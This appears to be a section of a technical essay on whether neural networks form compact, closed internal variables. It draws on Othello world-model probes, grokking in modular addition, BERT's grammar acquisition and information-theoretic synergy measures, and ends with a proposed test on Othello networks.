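The best-known candidate for a higher level inside a network comes from the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input for each game was only a list of squares in the order of play, without the rules or the layout of the board.

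The network's first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that begin with it, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

The game has a closed level that could account for this performance. Two orders of play that lead to the same position, with the same player to move, allow the same continuations. If the moves are random, the position is therefore a lumpable level of the game. To test whether the network tracks the position, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the activations whether a square is black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the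 rate of about 27% for an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time when applied to the network's seventh layer, compared with 26% for the untrained network.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probe failed. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), which is easy to read with weighted sums. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move, so its colour is a parity of two facts, which no weighted sum can compute.

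The mine-or-yours code also fits the symmetry account. Swapping the two colours and the player to move leaves the legal squares unchanged, and the code describes both versions of a position the same way. But this symmetry explains only a small part of the reduction, and most of it comes from replacing move sequences with positions, which works because the legal moves depend only on the current position.

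To test whether the network uses the board code, Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe read one square differently. They repeated the change in later layers because attention kept bringing back information about the original position. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves in the altered position, and reported that such changes can control the output. The 2023 paper controlled the output accurately just by adding vectors to the activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

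Researchers who analysed the inner workings of the original network found many narrow rules instead of a short algorithm. One rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when somebody plays A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong if one of those discs is "mine", but later layers usually correct the mistake. Krakauer and colleagues cite this "bag of heuristics" as a reason to think the internal model may be less compressed than it first seemed. They also consider the causal evidence weak.

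A network that works through many messy local rules could still have a closed level. A chip also works through a vast number of local operations, and the values of a program's variables are still closed. But if some of the network's rules misfire after certain orders of play, it will treat two identical positions differently. Its position variable will then be only approximately closed, and the deviation could be measurable. The experiments on the original network compare a fully trained network with an untrained one, so they don't show whether the board code formed when the network began to play legally or some time before.

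### Clocks, beliefs and grammar

The timing is clearer in modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, as on a clock with p hours. Small networks often memorise the sums in their training data and then, after much more training, suddenly begin to get new sums right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

A compact solution treats each number a as an angle, 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The sines and cosines of two angles give the cosine and sine of their sum, for example through

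cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

The network can then score each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is correct. With p = 97 and k = 1, a wrong answer next to the right one scores 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. With k = 20 it scores 0.27, so combining a few frequencies identifies the answer reliably. These waves suit the task because it has a symmetry. Adding 1 to both a and c turns every correct sum into another correct sum.

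Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. Removing the main frequencies ruined its performance. The waves had grown gradually during training, before accuracy on new sums jumped. So this network had a compact variable that affected its behaviour, but the variable didn't appear as suddenly as the ability did. Closure adds little here because the network gives one answer and stops, so there are no later states to predict from the variable. It would apply to a network that adds a long series of numbers one at a time, where the running total modulo p could be a closed level.

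Some models have to keep track of a variable as they process text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on text generated by hidden Markov models. The best possible predictor of such text keeps updating a belief about the hidden state, like the observer of the Ehrenfest gas. Two texts that lead to the same belief have the same possible futures, so the belief is a closed level of the text. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map could recover the belief from a transformer's activations, even when different beliefs gave the same next-token probabilities and differed only in their predictions for later tokens. The recovered beliefs became more accurate during training. However, this correlation does not show whether the model's later predictions depend on this part of its activations.

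Krakauer and colleagues consider BERT's acquisition of grammar a good candidate for emergence through scaling. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found that during a brief window of BERT's training, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and the loss fell steeply. The model's grammatical abilities improved soon afterwards. When the researchers discouraged this attention pattern during training, those abilities failed to develop properly. So the new internal structure appeared abruptly and was necessary for the ability. Krakauer and colleagues note that it also seems to allow a simpler description, but nobody has shown that this description predicts its own future.

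### Symbols inside language models

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compact description that covers many tasks at once. Adding up a vector for each word would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total, so McCoy and colleagues pair each word with a role, such as subject or object. They then multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. For example, if "cats" is 2, "dogs" is 5, subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), the two nouns add up to (2, 5) in "cats chase dogs" and (5, 2) in "dogs chase cats".

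McCoy and colleagues fitted descriptions of this kind to the internal vectors of seven language models. They tested one, GPT-OSS, much more thoroughly, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. For each task, at every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input with vectors from the formula. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. A formula that gave every word the same role did worse on all six tasks.

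McCoy and colleagues could also change one part of the description without changing the rest. When they replaced the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8, the model usually answered −34 instead of −14, and this kind of change worked 98% of the time. When they edited the description to move an adjective from a sentence's object to its subject, the model responded as if it had been given the altered sentence. Across 31 types of change, the average success rate was 90%. The formula even worked for combinations they had left out when fitting it, such as a familiar word in a role where it had never occurred. This suggests that the models combine words and roles systematically rather than storing each pair separately.

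These are the strongest interventions on any large model discussed here, because the formula replaces the model's vectors for almost the whole input. The description still contains every word of that input and its role, so it discards details of the vectors but hardly any of the text. McCoy and colleagues also fitted a separate formula to each layer and leave open how the network computes these structures, so they have found a simple code for the network's states but not a simple law for how those states change. They analysed finished models, so we also don't know when in training these structures form.

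*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to a law. Attention heads in early layers turn tokens into abstract variables according to how the tokens relate to one another. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and heads in later layers look up the token that variable stands for. If one could predict the middle step from the variables alone, whatever the original tokens were, the variables would form a closed level across layers.

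### Synergy during training

Several groups have applied formal measures of emergence to networks, but they have mostly measured synergy, the information that parts give together and not separately. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes synergy as the general standard, so that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Unlike a benchmark jump, this standard doesn't depend on how researchers score performance. But they still have to choose the parts, outcome, timescale and formula, and the result depends on those choices. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't supply them.

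Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is a switch from redundant information, which many neurons share, to synergistic information, which neurons carry only in combination. Training can reduce the loss right away by using information that single neurons carry. It can't improve a synergistic combination until several weights are right at once, so that progress comes late. If the conjecture is right, a penalty on complex dependencies between neurons should delay or prevent generalisation but leave memorisation intact, and a different result would count against it.

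Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, had already measured both quantities in networks that learned addition modulo 97. They used the O-information, which for n variables is

Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + Σⱼ [H(variable j) − H(all except j)],

where H is the uncertainty in bits. For three copies of one coin flip, Ω is +1, which indicates redundancy. For two coin flips and their parity, it is −1, which indicates synergy. Clauw and colleagues sorted 250 neurons into ten clusters and searched for the most synergistic and most redundant combinations. An early peak in synergy preceded grokking at the two lower settings of weight decay they tried, and networks with the two highest settings had less synergy and never generalised.

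The details fit the conjecture only in part. In Clauw and colleagues' networks, synergy was already falling and redundancy rising by the time accuracy on new sums improved. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) describes learning as a move from disordered, synergistic regimes to structured, redundant ones. That paper measures the network's output scores instead of its hidden neurons, which may explain the difference, but it also shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of parts. The causal evidence is tentative too. When Clauw and colleagues trained only the synergistic neurons and silenced the rest, one network generalised sooner than before, but the remaining neurons, trained on their own, did not do much worse.

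Measurements so far show gradual change in large models. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded how strongly each attention head responded while a model wrote 100 tokens, then calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, lacked this pattern at the start of training and developed it gradually.

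Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads harmed performance on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads did. In another model, reinforcement learning that updated only the more synergistic half of the heads improved accuracy more than updating a random half, although ordinary supervised training showed no such difference. The synergistic heads are evidently important, but they cluster in the middle layers, so a comparison with random heads from those layers would show whether synergy or position matters more. The study ranks parts of the network but doesn't identify a macroscopic variable or link the pattern to the onset of a particular ability.

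Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, come closest to connecting such a measure with performance over time. They trained 240 agents in six simulated environments, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a simple version of Minecraft, and tracked the causal emergence of 64 internal variables in each agent. Causal emergence during the first fifth of training predicted an agent's final reward better than any one of five standard measures, such as entropy. The five measures together predicted it better than causal emergence did in four environments, and adding causal emergence to the five improved the prediction in three. Changes in causal emergence from one step to the next had almost no relation to changes in reward. Pigozzi and Levin say that their results can't establish whether causal emergence drives learning.

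*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tracks Ψ across training epochs and treats an increase as more emergence, even when Ψ is negative. But Ψ can also rise just because the neurons duplicate one another less. A variable that many parts share, such as the magnet's direction, can be an excellent macroscopic variable and still show little synergy.

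### A decisive test

| Case | Compact variable | Does changing it change behaviour? | Timing relative to the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | the position | yes | not measured |
| Modular addition | angles at a few frequencies | yes | grew gradually before the jump |
| Text from hidden Markov models | the belief | not shown | improved during training |
| Grammar in BERT | none yet, but a pattern of attention | yes | appeared abruptly, shortly before |
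| Symbolic structure | words paired with roles | yes | not measured |
| Synergistic heads | none | damaging the heads does | formed gradually, with no single ability tracked |
| Simulated agents | none | not tested | early values predicted final reward |

None of these studies measures whether the variable is closed within the network. Othello would be a good place to start, because the candidate variable is known and many orders of play lead to the same position. The network should choose the moves for both players, so that nothing outside it affects the game. Researchers would save copies of the network throughout training and test whether the order of play helps to predict each copy's next move once the position is known.

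A toy version shows what to expect. Suppose there are two positions, P and Q, that each arise from two orders of play, and all four orders are equally common. The table gives the probability that the network plays a certain move after each order, and the information that the full order and the position alone give about whether it plays that move:

| Stage | P, by either order | Q, by either order | Full order | Position | Gap |
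|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| partly trained | 90%, 50% | 50%, 10% | 0.266 bits | 0.119 bits | 0.147 |
| fully trained | 95%, 95% | 5%, 5% | 0.714 bits | 0.714 bits | 0 |

The gap is zero before training only because the network's moves depend on nothing, so it has to be interpreted together with how much information the position gives about the move. Random groupings provide a comparison. For example, grouping the first order for P with the first order for Q, and the second order for P with the second order for Q, gives no information about the fully trained network's move and leaves a gap of 0.714 bits. A level has formed if the position's gap shrinks while its information about the move grows, and random groupings of the same sizes keep a large gap.

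Liu and Zhang offer a second measure that looks for the worst case instead of the average. Their closure defect is

ε = sup d(Φ(Kx), K′Φ(x)),

where K moves the full state x forward by one step, Φ coarse-grains it, K′ is the proposed higher-level rule, d is a distance and "sup" means the largest value over all the states under study. For the partly trained network, the best rule based on position gives the move a probability of 70% in P and 30% in Q. The true figures differ from this by 20 percentage points, so the defect is 0.2 if d is the difference in probability. The average gap could hide a rare order of play that the network handles badly, and the defect would expose it.

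In a real network, the researchers would train one program to predict the next move from the positions so far, and another to predict it from both those positions and the network's activations. The difference between the two programs' losses on new games, in bits, estimates the gap. The researchers should use the positions that a probe decodes from the activations, because the true position is a closed level of the game whether or not the network represents it. They should also alter the activations so that the probe decodes a different position, and check that the network's moves change to match.

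Whether and when the gap closes would distinguish between explanations. If it closes at the checkpoint where illegal moves become rare, the level and the ability appear together. If it closes gradually before then, as the results on modular addition suggest it might, the ability jumps late in a smoother internal change. If it never closes, either the network plays legally without this level or the probe has missed the relevant variable.

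Repeating the procedure with networks of many sizes, using dozens of random seeds for each size, would show whether the level forms abruptly at a certain size or becomes more likely as networks grow. The test would be much harder to run on an ability such as solving word problems, because nobody yet knows which compact variable to look for.
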